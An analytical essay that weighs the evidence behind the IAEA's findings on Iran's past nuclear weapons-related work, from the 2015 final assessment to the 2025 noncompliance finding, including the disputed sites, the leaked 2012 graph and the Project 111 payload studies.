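The agency used satellite images to follow containers moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran was storing nuclear equipment there. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, Iran cleaned up the site in 2018 and 2019.

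Iran said that a tenant had made minor changes to the land before returning it to the landlord. It also said that workers had cut up the containers on the spot, and it showed the agency a video to prove that this could be done quickly. The agency thinks some containers left the site intact. If so, any equipment or nuclear material inside them may still exist, and the agency does not know where it is.

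The IAEA also reported that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared site where Iran had made uranium metal. A match like this can link a warehouse to a particular source of uranium. Iran replied that the agency had never shared this information with it.

However, the agency's account does not explain everything found at Turquzabad. In its reply, Iran refers to uranium enriched to as much as 18 percent and says that neither it nor the agency knows where the material came from. Varamin could not have produced this uranium, because a conversion plant does not enrich uranium.

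#### Iran's claim of sabotage

Iran's main explanation for the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad is that someone planted them. This is conceivable, since Israeli agents removed an archive from a Tehran warehouse and scattering a little uranium would have been easier. But the saboteurs would have needed uranium with the right signature, and they would have had to plant it both at a site Iran had dismantled years earlier and at another where Iran was moving containers for its own reasons.

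Iran presented what it called traces of sabotage to a senior IAEA official on 28 May 2025, more than six years after inspectors sampled Turquzabad. It said supporting documents could follow "in due course". Until it provides them, undeclared nuclear work is the more likely explanation.

#### Marivan

The agency places the 2003 multipoint initiation experiment at a location called "Marivan". The name refers to the location, not the region around it, and Iran said in its reply that the site is at Abadeh. Inspectors visited it in August 2020.

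The visit settled little. Iran said another country had operated a mine and a chemical laboratory at the site and had contaminated it with uranium. The IAEA called this explanation "possible" and said in May 2023 that it had no further questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

The agency maintained its account of the explosive tests. By 2025 it had concluded that Iran carried out several at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale implosion systems. It also believed that Iran had tested protective shielding for neutron detectors to prepare for a "cold test", a test of an assembled device whose core cannot produce a nuclear explosion. This is commonly the last check before a state builds the weapon itself. The agency had no information about whether Iran had carried out the cold test.

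Iran said the explosions were controlled disposals of old or faulty munitions. That would explain blast damage and explosive residue, but disposing of ordinary munitions does not require neutron detectors. The agency said the housing for the detectors was identical to housing developed at Lavisan-Shian. Iran objected that the evidence consisted of photographs from Israel that nobody had authenticated.

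Inspectors might have learned more from the control bunker at the test site, but they could not enter it in 2020, and Iran later demolished it. Another building at Marivan had also disappeared, which Iran blamed on people scavenging for scrap metal.

### The conclusions of May 2025

In November 2024, the Board of Governors asked for an assessment of the "possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" in Iran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). That request was narrower than the 2011 inquiry, which covered weapons work whether or not it involved nuclear material.

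The agency came to two main conclusions about the past. The first was that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other sites had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quoted that phrase from the confidential report. The second was that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

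Marivan is in the first group but not the second, so the agency did not find that Iran had failed to declare anything at the site with the clearest signs of weapons work. This is probably because Iran had offered a possible explanation for the uranium there, and a state's safeguards agreement does not require it to declare an explosive test that uses no nuclear material.

The agency also wrote of a "nuclear programme" rather than a nuclear weapons program. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker have no doubt that it meant the AMAD Plan, and they criticize it for not using the name. They also think a comprehensive assessment should have included roughly 15 other major AMAD sites described in the archive Israel took. They are right that the agency's wording makes it hard to tell what the program was for. But the Board had asked about nuclear material, and the agency could answer that without deciding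 whether Iran had been building a bomb.

The agency reported no credible indications that Iran was still running an undeclared structured program, a finding Iran quoted in its reply. Rafael Grossi, the director general, nevertheless told the Board that he could not give an assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful until Iran resolved the outstanding questions (UN News, 2025). The two statements are compatible because the agency can lack both evidence of current weapons work and the access it would need to rule it out.

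#### Iran's objections

Iran complained that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015 and that the new report contradicted the Final Assessment. Iran was right about the contradiction. In 2015 the agency had found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted to, and had stopped treating the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory's uranium as a problem. In 2025 it described a secret conversion plant and concluded that undeclared uranium metal from the same laboratory had been used in weapons-related experiments.

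But the agency had new evidence by then, including samples from places it had not visited before 2015. The Board's decision to end its discussion of the earlier questions had not released Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material.

Iran also objected that the agency had relied on information from Israel, which it called its "arch enemy". This objection is serious for the photographs from Marivan, which outsiders can't check, but much weaker for the uranium particles, because IAEA inspectors collected the samples themselves. Unless the sabotage claim is true, Israel's motives did not affect what the samples contained.

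#### The Board's resolution

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution described years of obstruction, including cleaned-up sites and inaccurate explanations, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The resolution did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which diplomats said would require a second resolution, as it had after the Board's 2005 finding. Iran responded by announcing countermeasures, including a new enrichment site. Israel attacked the next day, and inspectors soon lost most of their access.

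The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and Iran's failure to cooperate. The Board did not need to decide whether Iran had designed a warhead or tested parts of one.

### How long the evidence lasts

Uranium particles lasted longest of the traces at these sites. At Varamin, they were still detectable about 16 years after a deliberate clean-up. The particles settle into soil and cracks and decay too slowly to affect inspections, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single one. But inspectors can rarely tell from a particle when it arrived or why anyone was using the uranium, and civilian and military conversion plants can leave the same kind of particle.

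Traces of explosives work are easier to remove. Many explosive compounds break down or wash away, and workers can quickly take out a chamber or knock down a bunker. Satellite photographs last much longer, partly because the inspected state doesn't control them. In 2015 the IAEA could still obtain pictures of Parchin, taken 15 years earlier, that it had not seen before. A satellite can only photograph the outside of a building, though, so the pictures could show that a cylinder had been at Parchin but not what anyone had fired inside it.

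If a team deletes every copy of a computer file containing a bomb calculation, inspectors will find no trace of it by swiping the office. A surviving copy can last indefinitely and may show the purpose of the work far more clearly than any particle could. But it is hard to show where a copy came from, because it need not have any physical connection to the office that produced it. Iran's 2008 forgery claim relied partly on this difficulty.

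The IAEA's findings were strongest when it could check one kind of evidence against another. At Varamin, it had documents describing a secret uranium plant, and its inspectors then found uranium there. If the documents about a hydrodynamic experiment are accurate and the team used only substitutes for nuclear material, inspectors may have no comparable trace to find.

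## Work with almost no other use: neutron initiators, bomb calculations and warhead design

Iran said its detonators and multipoint initiation work had other uses, and the IAEA could check whether those uses fitted the facts. Iran offered almost no such explanations for neutron initiators, calculations about a bomb's core, or the new missile payload, and instead denied that the work had happened. A country that had never done the work would deny it, but so would one that had done it and could think of no believable excuse. The dispute was therefore much more about whether the evidence was genuine than about what the work was for.

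Even these activities resemble ordinary work. Many laboratories use neutron sources, reactor engineers calculate how neutrons travel, and any country with missiles designs payloads for them. The IAEA had to show that Iran had worked on the particular versions that only a nuclear weapon requires.

### Neutron initiators before 2018

The IAEA was concerned about a shock-driven neutron initiator, which produces neutrons when an explosion compresses it. It is hard to think of a civilian use for such a device, because it works only once. Laboratories need neutron sources to calibrate their instruments, but they use other kinds because they want a source that lasts.

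In 2008 the IAEA's director general told the Board that the agency had no information about Iran designing or making initiators. By 2011 one member state had told the agency that Iran had worked on manufacturing parts suitable for an initiator. Another had said that Iran may have tested how well such parts produced neutrons, and had cleaned the place afterwards. The agency also heard that Iran had begun a four-year program in about 2006 to validate the design, partly with a non-nuclear substitute. The two-page paper that ElBaradei rejected had reached the agency in 2009, so at least some of the new evidence was of the kind that Kelley distrusted.

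The IAEA's Final Assessment disclosed that even before the Road-map talks of 2015, the agency had come to regard one indicator of initiator manufacture as "weaker than previously considered". The agency did not say which indicator or why, but it may have been the link to the clandestine supply network. In 2011 the agency had described the suspected initiator as consistent with design information that the network allegedly gave Iran. In 2015 it found no sign of any Iranian activity that it could trace directly to that information. The later finding does not contradict the 2011 description, but makes it less significant.

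Iran told the agency in September 2015 that it had done no work on shock-driven neutron sources, "practical or theoretical". It did describe civilian research in which scientists at one Iranian institution used an electrical machine called a plasma focus to produce short pulses of neutrons and develop detectors for them. In October, Iran showed the agency that institution's equipment. The research was a good explanation for an interest in neutron pulses and detectors, but it did not address the allegation itself, because a plasma focus does not need explosives. The research also showed that Iran had people who could have measured the output of an initiator.

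The agency assessed Iran's detonators, multipoint system and computer modeling, but it gave no assessment of whether Iran had worked on initiators. It probably could not have reached a conclusion with one weakened indicator, a flat denial and no physical evidence.

### Lavisan-Shian

The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 reopened the question. If its 2003 minutes are authentic, the Iranian program's own managers thought they could not justify neutron research as defensive, long before the IAEA heard of the work.

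In 2019 the agency asked Iran about Lavisan-Shian, the former home of the Physics Research Centre, among other matters. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) records that in January 2022 the agency gave Iran its assessment that undeclared uranium metal had been processed at the site at least twice. The agency also told Iran that it no longer considered the matter outstanding. It had concluded that further effort was unlikely to achieve anything, since Iran was supplying no information, the ground had been levelled and almost twenty years had passed. It had not accepted an Iranian explanation.

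The agency did not give a purpose for the uranium in its account of the site that February, but it did on 31 May 2025. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quoted the finding that Iran had used the metal "in the production of explosively-driven neutron sources" at least twice in 2003. These sources are also called shock-driven initiators. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency also concluded that Iran had made them for testing and then tested them with explosives.

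This was a much firmer claim than any the agency had made before. In 2011 it had written that Iran "may" have experimented with initiators, and in 2015 it had reached no conclusion. The work also used uranium, which Iran had to declare whatever it was for, so the agency could find that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement at Lavisan-Shian without ruling on whether Iran had been building a bomb.

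#### How strong the finding is

Because Iran had cleared the site, no inspector has found a trace of this work there, and the details must come mainly from documents.

Uranium accounting gives them some support. The agency believes the metal came from experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in the 1990s. It had accepted the laboratory's accounts by 2015, but inspectors' measurements in 2022 reopened the matter. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the missing uranium, and later that year it said more was missing than it had first thought.

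The inspectors took these measurements themselves, so this evidence does not depend on Israel. The gap in the accounts shows that uranium metal is missing, but according to Albright and colleagues, the agency cannot tell whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it.

Where Iran tested the initiators is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post noted in its account of Albright's analysis that the agency gave two dates, in February and July 2003, but no location. Albright and colleagues say that some of the tests took place in the explosives chamber at Parchin. If so, the two uranium particles that inspectors found there in 2015 might have come from those tests, but two particles are too few to establish a connection.

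Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA objected that the agency had closed the matter of Lavisan-Shian in 2004 and was now raising new claims without supplying any documents. Iran was partly wrong that the claims were new, because the agency had given it the assessment about uranium metal more than three years earlier and had repeated it publicly that February. But the neutron sources do seem to have been new, and Iran said nobody had yet discussed them with it. The agency should have put such a serious charge to Iran first, even if it expected another denial.

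Iran also pointed out that the material at the laboratory had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A seal can show that nobody has touched the material since inspectors applied it, but not what someone had removed earlier.

Iran probably made and tested initiators in 2003, and its denial of even theoretical work is hard to believe. The evidence for the four-year program after 2006 is no better than in 2011, because the findings about Lavisan-Shian all concern the earlier period.

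### Computer models of a bomb

Reactor physicists and designers of conventional weapons routinely use much of the physics in a bomb calculation. A calculation is usually specific to nuclear weapons because of the object the researcher chooses to model. For example, a researcher might model the core of an implosion weapon as it is compressed, rather than a reactor or an artillery shell, and then calculate the size of the nuclear explosion.

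Two member states told the IAEA that Iran had carried out studies of this last kind in 2008 and 2009. The agency saw the models and results, and wrote that the studies' application to "anything other than a nuclear explosive" was unclear. This was among its strongest statements in the 2011 Annex about whether work had only a weapons use. The allegation was one of the most worrying because the alleged studies took place well after the 2003 halt.

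A member state reported that in 2005 SADAT, the successor to the AMAD Plan, arranged to set up a centre for hydrodynamic calculations and a databank on how materials behave under extreme pressure. Another reported that a senior SADAT official asked Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran that year for help with complex calculations about uranium compressed by explosives. The databank could have many uses, but the request to the university, if it happened, is harder to explain as civilian work because it specified both uranium and explosives.

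#### What Iran said

Iran gave a different answer for each kind of modeling.

Iran acknowledged the neutron calculations, which Iranian researchers had published openly. In October 2014 it told the agency that the publications came from the work of a named person who had written a doctoral thesis, and in April 2015 it showed inspectors the thesis. A reactor physicist could easily have the same record of a thesis and open publications.

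Iran also acknowledged that modeling high explosives had conventional military uses, but said that these were no concern of the agency's and that it could not discuss them. Many governments would refuse to discuss such work with foreign inspectors, but the refusal meant the agency could not tell a study of armour-piercing charges from a study of an implosion system.

Finally, it said that nobody in Iran had ever modeled a nuclear explosive device.

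The IAEA noticed that some of the wording and parameters in the open publications matched those in the secret studies that member states had described. The same researchers may have produced both, which is the obvious explanation, or a forger may have produced the secret studies, since anyone inventing a study by an Iranian physicist would sensibly start with what the physicist had published. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to find correct information in the secret studies that was not in the publications and that an outsider could not have known. The agency did not report finding any.

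#### The finding of 2015

The agency nevertheless concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It wrote this without the qualifications it attached to most other subjects. For example, it had said only that the detonator and multipoint technology had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive.

The agency then noted the "incomplete and fragmented nature of those calculations". Iran's researchers may never have finished the work, or may have done parts of it without a common plan, which would fit the agency's view that activities after 2003 were uncoordinated. The gaps may also partly reflect which files member states had obtained, since an intelligence service that copies only some files will have an incomplete set even if the owner has all of them. The agency evidently meant the remark as a judgment of Iran's progress, but the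 evidence supports that judgment only if the agency had seen most of the calculations that existed.

Computer modeling of this kind has almost no use outside weapons work, but it is very hard to observe because staff can do it alongside legitimate research. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) later argued that such modeling could advance Iran's weapons work "under a well-developed cover". That is plausible, but the difficulty of detecting this modeling is not evidence that Iran is doing it.

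### The graph of 2012

The public has seen very little of the evidence for these calculations. The main exception is a graph, which on balance weakened the case against Iran.

In September 2012, reports appeared that the IAEA had received significant new intelligence about Iran's modeling of warhead yields. Thielmann and Davenport, in *Clarifying the Record on Iran's Alleged Nuclear Weapons Program*, thought this intelligence might only add detail to the 2011 allegations. On 27 November, the Associated Press (2012) published a story about a diagram leaked by officials from a country critical of Iran. The diagram was said to show that Iranian scientists had simulated a weapon more than three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The officials wanted to strengthen the argument for stopping Iran's program, and they did not allow the AP to name their country.

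Physicists quickly found that the graph was wrong. One curve showed power and the other showed energy, and the two did not agree. If the printed units were correct, the explosion would have been roughly 35 times as large as the biggest nuclear test ever. Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress called the graph "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

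Three days after the story, diplomats conceded that the graph was flawed, according to the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*. Albright had found that changing the unit on one axis gave the yield originally reported. A senior diplomat, whom the AP described as neutral on Iran, said that the IAEA agreed with this correction and also had a spreadsheet with the right data. He said that the IAEA attributed both the spreadsheet and the graph to Majid Shahriari, an Iranian nuclear scientist assassinated in 2010. According to the diplomat, Shahriari had deliberately simplified the graph so that government officials could follow it.

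The simplification explanation is not very convincing, because a wrong unit would hardly have helped an official who could not understand the original one. An ordinary labelling mistake seems more likely, and either a scientist or a forger could have made it. The spreadsheet would be much better evidence, but no independent physicist has been able to examine it in public.

#### Copies of published work

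Critics also found similar curves in the open literature. WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction* compared the graph with data from a 1972 paper by scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Inter Press Service reported that the graph closely resembled one in an academic article from January 2009, and that the IAEA had known of the article when it appeared.

This resemblance is weaker evidence of forgery than the critics suggested. Explosions governed by the same physics produce similar curves, and an Iranian scientist could have read the same journals as a forger. One of the diplomats accepted that similar graphs were easy to find but said this did not matter given everything else the agency knew.

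The articles do raise a different problem for the IAEA. If academics publish models of nuclear explosions in ordinary journals, such calculations can be used for academic papers as well as for bombs, so the agency's 2011 claim that it could see no other application was slightly too strong for yield curves in general. The claim is more convincing for a detailed model of a particular core, especially one that people in a defence organization made and kept secret, but then much of the suspicion comes from who did the work and why they hid it.

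The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed graph weakens case against Iran nuclear program* went further and argued that nothing on the diagram firmly showed it was about a nuclear explosion. The Farsi caption mentioned only changes in output and energy during a "power pulse". The article also asked how Iran was supposed to come clean about the graph if it was a hoax. The question has no good answer, since Iran had no way to show that a file had never been on one of its computers.

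The senior diplomat confirmed that the graph was one of those behind the 2011 Annex. The agency had realized it was flawed soon after receiving it. The error does not show that the other studies were false. The Arms Control Association's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* was also right that the agency had already reported the modeling allegations a year earlier. But readers of the Annex could not have known that at least one of the diagrams contained a mistake that a physics student could find. This is a reason to trust the agency's description of the unpublished material somewhat less.

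### Project 111

The alleged studies documentation contained more about the missile payload than about almost anything else. According to the IAEA, six engineering groups worked on Project 111 in 2002 and 2003. They used commercial software to examine at least 14 successive designs for the Shahab 3's payload chamber and to see whether the contents would survive launch and flight. They also considered physical stress tests and made limited preparations for assembling the parts.

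Any country that wanted to put a new payload on a missile would do most of this work. The agency acknowledged that the studies might be relevant to a non-nuclear payload but called them "highly relevant to a nuclear weapon programme".

In September 2015 Iran showed the IAEA videos of the three workshops it had earlier kept inspectors out of, and in October inspectors visited the two that were still operating. The IAEA verified that these were the workshops in the documents and had the features and capabilities described there.

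This is slight evidence that the documents are genuine, because a forger could have learned the names of real workshops but would have needed better information to describe what was inside. The visits did not show what the workshops had made in 2002 and 2003, and a workshop that can make parts for a warhead mock-up can presumably make parts for many other things.

#### The firing system

The documentation also described a prototype firing system that could set off the payload either in the air above the target or on impact.

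A bomb designer needs such a system, but so do designers of many conventional and chemical warheads. The agency therefore asked what kind of payload would need everything in the documents. It worked with experts from member states that had not supplied the information, a sensible precaution against letting the accusers interpret their own evidence. It presented the result to member states in February 2008.

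#### The elimination table

The table in Attachment 2 of the 2011 Annex compared six possible payloads: biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse (a device for disabling electronics), satellite and nuclear. The experts graded each payload against six features and then against the package as a whole, on a scale from "likely" to "impossible". The table below is a reconstruction of how each feature might help to tell the payloads apart. It does not reproduce the experts' grades.

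| Feature in the documents | Candidates it counts against | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Size and weight | None decisively | Engineers can build many payloads to fit a given space |
| High-voltage generator | Chemical, biological | A simple charge is enough to burst a container |
| Explosion above the target | Satellite | A satellite is not supposed to explode |
| Several detonators | Satellite, chemical, biological | A small bursting charge would not usually need them |
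| No way to release the payload or its contents, and no antenna | Satellite, chemical, biological, probably electromagnetic pulse | A satellite has to separate and communicate, an agent has to spread, and a pulse device has to transmit |
| Deep shaft in a sketch of a test | Everything except nuclear | Engineers can test an ordinary warhead without one |

A satellite is easy to rule out. Chemical and biological payloads are harder, because an army might well want to release them in the air, but they are a poor fit for a sealed chamber with several detonators. On this reconstruction, ordinary high explosive is the hardest to rule out. It can explode above a target without being released, and some conventional munitions use several detonators. Iran later said that it had developed multipoint initiation for conventional munitions. The case against high explosive therefore depends heavily on the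 test shaft.

This matters because the shaft comes from a sketch of a test, not a drawing of the payload. If the sketch was misfiled or belonged to another project, the high-explosive explanation would be much harder to dismiss. The experts ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might be expected to explode in the air. That conclusion is reasonable for the package as a whole, but stronger than any single feature of the payload would justify.

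Elimination also fails if the real payload was not on the list of candidates. Even when it works, it identifies what the engineers were designing but doesn't show that anyone built it.

In May 2008 Iran conceded that the papers, if true, described a nuclear weapons program. It could instead have disputed the argument, for example by naming a seventh kind of payload or arguing that the sketch was unrelated. By conceding, Iran gave up the dual-use defence for Project 111, although it kept using that defence for other work.

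The concession did little to weaken Iran's position, because Iran was claiming that the documents were forged. A forger would want the documents to fit only a nuclear warhead, so ruling out the alternatives doesn't make the documents more likely to be genuine. If the Project 111 papers are genuine, though, Iran was designing a nuclear warhead for a missile.

Later evidence makes it more likely that the documents are authentic. The archive describes a plan for five missile warheads, and the workshops turned out to be real. Porter's objection that the drawings showed an outdated missile nose still has no fully satisfying answer, but explaining everything else would require a great deal of successful forgery.

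### Preparing for a test

The IAEA also reported that Iran might have prepared for a nuclear test. A member state said that Iran had tested several times whether its equipment for firing EBW detonators would work over the long distance between a firing point and a device at the bottom of a deep shaft.

Firing a detonator a long way down a hole could be preparation for an underground nuclear explosion, but an engineer working on the borehole devices that Iran cited for its detonators would also need to do it. The dates are again a problem for Iran, because the agency placed the suspected preparations in 2002 and 2003, years before the oil and gas industry's stated need.

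The alleged studies documentation also included a Farsi document on the logistics and safety arrangements for a nuclear test. Another member state told the agency that these arrangements directly reflected those that nuclear-weapon states had used in their own tests. An oil company would have no use for such a document. The resemblance to foreign practice could mean that Iranian planners copied a method that worked, or that a forger with access to a weapons program's records did.

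By 2015 the agency had received nothing further on the subject, and it described the document more cautiously, writing that Iran had possessed documentation relevant to the explosive safety arrangements for a nuclear test. It did not say that Iran had chosen a site or scheduled a test. The archive later provided a clearer statement of intent, a plan that included an underground test. But in 2003 Iran had no highly enriched uranium for a device, so any test it was preparing for was still years away.

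## Studies or a weapons program: the IAEA's final assessment of 2015

In the summer of 2015 the IAEA had five months to reach a single judgment on 12 areas of suspicion, for which the evidence varied widely in quality. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 that did not go beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. Supporters and opponents of the nuclear deal both quoted this judgment.

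### The Road-map

Amano and Salehi signed the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) on 14 July, the day Iran and the six powers concluded the nuclear deal. It had four deadlines:

- 15 August: Iran would supply written explanations and documents.

- 15 September: the agency would review them and send questions about anything ambiguous. It did so a week early.

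- 15 October: the two sides would finish their work in Iran. Experts met on seven days, and inspectors visited places of interest on five. Parchin had a separate arrangement.

- 15 December: Amano would give the Board of Governors his final assessment. The two sides held a last technical meeting in Vienna on 24 November, and he delivered the assessment on 2 December.

For each of the 12 areas, the agency listed the indicators from the 2011 Annex, explained what it had learned since then, and asked Iran about both.

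The Road-map set a date for every step but no standard for an adequate answer, so Iran could meet its deadline by sending documents regardless of their content. In the Belfer Center's *Belfer Experts Comment on New IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear program*, Trevor Findlay called the Road-map "vague as to its status and imprecise as to its meaning". Iran and the IAEA completed every step on time. But Iran gave no answer on three of the 12 matters it was asked about, according to *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

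### From 12 areas to one judgment

The IAEA first analysed its information area by area. It then formed an overall view by considering the "nature, amount and coherence" of the same information over time.

The agency did not define these terms. "Nature" presumably means the kind of information, since a sample that inspectors took themselves is stronger evidence than a government's report. "Coherence" presumably means that the people, places and dates agreed, and still agreed as new information arrived. The agency gave no weights, so readers can't recalculate the result and can only judge whether it seems reasonable.

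The table gives the agency's verdict on each area. The last column applies the four-class scale, which the agency did not use.

| Area | The IAEA's verdict in 2015 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Management structure | A suitable structure existed before the end of 2003 | Many other uses |
| Procurement | Some relevant purchases and attempts, none known after 2007 | Many other uses |
| Nuclear material | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted | General capability |
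| Nuclear components | No activity directly traceable to the supply network's documents | No other use |
| Detonators | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, with growing use elsewhere | Few other uses |
| Multipoint initiation | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, with a small number of alternatives | Few other uses |
| Hydrodynamic experiments | Evidence did not support Iran's account of the Parchin building | Few other uses |
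| Computer modeling | Iran modeled a nuclear explosive device, but incompletely | No other use |
| Neutron initiator | No verdict | No other use |
| Preparing a test | No verdict and no new information | No other use |
| Fitting a payload to a missile | Two workshops confirmed, nothing else new | Few other uses |
| Fuzing, arming and firing | No verdict and no new information | Many other uses |

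Of the four areas in the "no other use" class, the agency made a positive finding only on computer modeling. Its findings on detonators and multipoint initiation were also fairly firm, but both technologies have other uses. The agency did not mention procurement or neutron initiators separately in its summary.

The overall judgment therefore depends heavily on the management structure, because the agency's other evidence consisted of some unfinished calculations and several technologies that an ordinary army might want.

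The agency had also learned little since 2011. Richard Nephew of Columbia University, another of the Belfer Center specialists, thought the agency had essentially based its conclusion on the information it already had then.

### Combining weak indicators

The IAEA wrote that its 2011 information came from "a wide variety of independent sources". The combined strength of the 12 areas of evidence depends heavily on whether those sources really were independent. An example with invented numbers shows why.

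Suppose an analyst begins by giving a country a 10 percent chance of having a weapons program, which is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then receives four reports, on detonators, a missile payload, a firing system and preparations for a test. Each is weak evidence, which the analyst thinks is three times as likely to appear if the country has a program as if it doesn't.

If the four reports are independent, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). This raises the odds of a program from 1:9 to 81:9, and the probability from 10 percent to 90 percent.

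Now suppose that all four reports come from one set of documents, so someone who forged the report about detonators could also have forged the one about a missile. The analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance of receiving such a set if the country has a program, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, because the set might be forged. The set is then three times as likely if there is a program, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of only 25 percent.

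The truth will usually be somewhere in between. Four consistent reports are harder to forge than one, so each report after the first might multiply the odds by 1.2, which would bring the probability to about 37 percent. If the four reports came from two independent sources, and each source counted once, the probability would be 50 percent.

The IAEA's information on the missile payload and the firing system came from the alleged studies documentation, as did the document about safety arrangements for a test, so these three areas should not count as separate confirmations.

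Other evidence is harder to group. *Resolving concerns about Iran's nuclear programme*, Tariq Rauf's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, describes the allegations as based mainly on intelligence. Governments share intelligence, so reports from two member states may have come from the same source.

The judgment about the years before 2003 probably holds even after this discount, because Iran itself confirmed that it had developed detonators and multipoint initiation, as well as much of what the agency knew about the organizations. The finding that Iran modeled a nuclear device as late as 2009 is more open to doubt, because it depends on information from member states.

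Reliance on the alleged studies documentation can also help the agency's case, because evidence that authenticates the documentation strengthens every area that relies on it. If the archive later taken from Tehran is genuine, it did this.

### The overall wording

On 26 November 2015, Amano warned that his report would "not be black and white", according to USIP. Less than three weeks later, in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2015), he claimed to have given "clear answers" about whether Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive and whether it was still doing so. The warning was more accurate, because each part of the judgment leaves an important question open.

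#### A coordinated effort before the end of 2003

The IAEA assessed that "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" had taken place as a coordinated effort. This assessment covers what people in Iran did and how they organized it, but not quite why they did it, since a detonator can be relevant to a bomb even if the engineer wanted it for an oil well.

Many readers inferred a purpose that the assessment did not state. Davenport (2016), in *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*, reported that the IAEA had found that Iran pursued a nuclear weapons program. That is a fair inference, since it is hard to think of another reason to coordinate all these activities. Martin Malin of the Belfer Center drew the same inference, but he expected Iran to reply that work can be relevant to a weapon without being aimed at one.

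The agency also did not explain why its overall judgment treated the coordination of such work as established. In its finding on management, it wrote only that Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of that work.

Even if the work was meant for weapons, it would still be unclear how much Iran's leaders had decided. Gary Samore, also at the Belfer Center, thought the findings pointed to an effort to create the option of building weapons, without a political decision to build them. The archive's plan for five warheads is evidence against that reading, but the archive became public only after Samore wrote.

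#### Some activities after 2003

"Some" is vague enough to cover work by two physicists or two hundred. The computer modeling was the only weapons-specific work that the agency firmly dated to these years. The agency said the later activities were not part of a coordinated effort, but it did not say whether it had evidence that they were separate or only lacked evidence of coordination. The second seems more likely, because the agency had admitted in 2011 that it knew less about this period.

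Henry Ensher, the American ambassador, told the Board that certain activities had continued "until at least 2009", according to USIP's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*. He treated 2009, the last year for which the agency had evidence, as the earliest year in which the work could have stopped, but the agency had not drawn that conclusion.

#### Nothing beyond studies and certain competences

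The agency judged that the activities had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain technical competences and capabilities. "Capabilities" is broad enough to include the detonators that Iran had developed, but people often quote only the studies, which makes the work sound as if it was all on paper. The agency seems to have meant that Iran had not finished a weapon design or assembled a device, although it did not say how much work remained.

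An upper limit of this kind is difficult to establish, because one unknown project could exceed it. The agency had been unable to verify what happened at Parchin and had reached no conclusion about initiators. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *Initial Reactions to the IAEA's PMD Report*, wrote on the day the agency's report was released that the truth was "probably far more extensive". The agency's later findings support them. In 2025 it described full-scale tests of implosion systems and explosive tests of neutron initiators, all in 2003, and these are hard to describe as feasibility studies.

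Nephew thought the ambiguity could hurt both sides. Because Iran had confirmed nothing, its opponents would have to assume the worst about what it knew. And if the United States later wanted help stopping an expansion of Iran's program, other countries could cite this clause as proof that the threat was small.

#### No credible indications after 2009

Samore pointed out that this clause could mean either that Iran had stopped or that nobody was detecting the work any more. Heinonen added in the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* that the agency might have had information that had not yet passed its vetting, and that intelligence often arrives after a delay. He also said Iran might have become better at keeping secrets.

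The clause is reassuring only to the extent that the agency was likely to notice the work. In a reaction that USIP published, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called the clause a strong indication that Iran had abandoned a coordinated weapons effort. That conclusion is reasonable for something on the scale of the AMAD Plan, with its purchases, workshops and hundreds of letters and reports, but much less so for a few people running calculations on their own computers.

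#### No diversion of nuclear material

The agency found "no credible indications" that nuclear material had been diverted from peaceful use in connection with the possible military dimensions of Iran's program. A team can design a warhead and test its explosives without diverting any uranium, so this finding does not show that the program had always been peaceful. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, nevertheless said that it "clearly shows" this, as Davenport reported.

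In Arms Control Wonk's *The JCPOA and the Broader Conclusion* (2015), verification specialist Andreas Persbo inferred from the agency's use of the word "credible" that it had received some indications of diversion but had not found them compelling. He contrasted this with its statement that it had found no indications, credible or otherwise, of an undeclared fuel cycle.

That may be too much weight for one adjective, since Findlay regarded much of the wording as routine. But member states had told the agency that the AMAD Plan had some uranium metal available, which it had not used. The IAEA said that the amount of any such material would have been within the uncertainties of its accounting, so the accounts could not show whether it existed. Ten years later, the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal after all.

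### The Board's resolution

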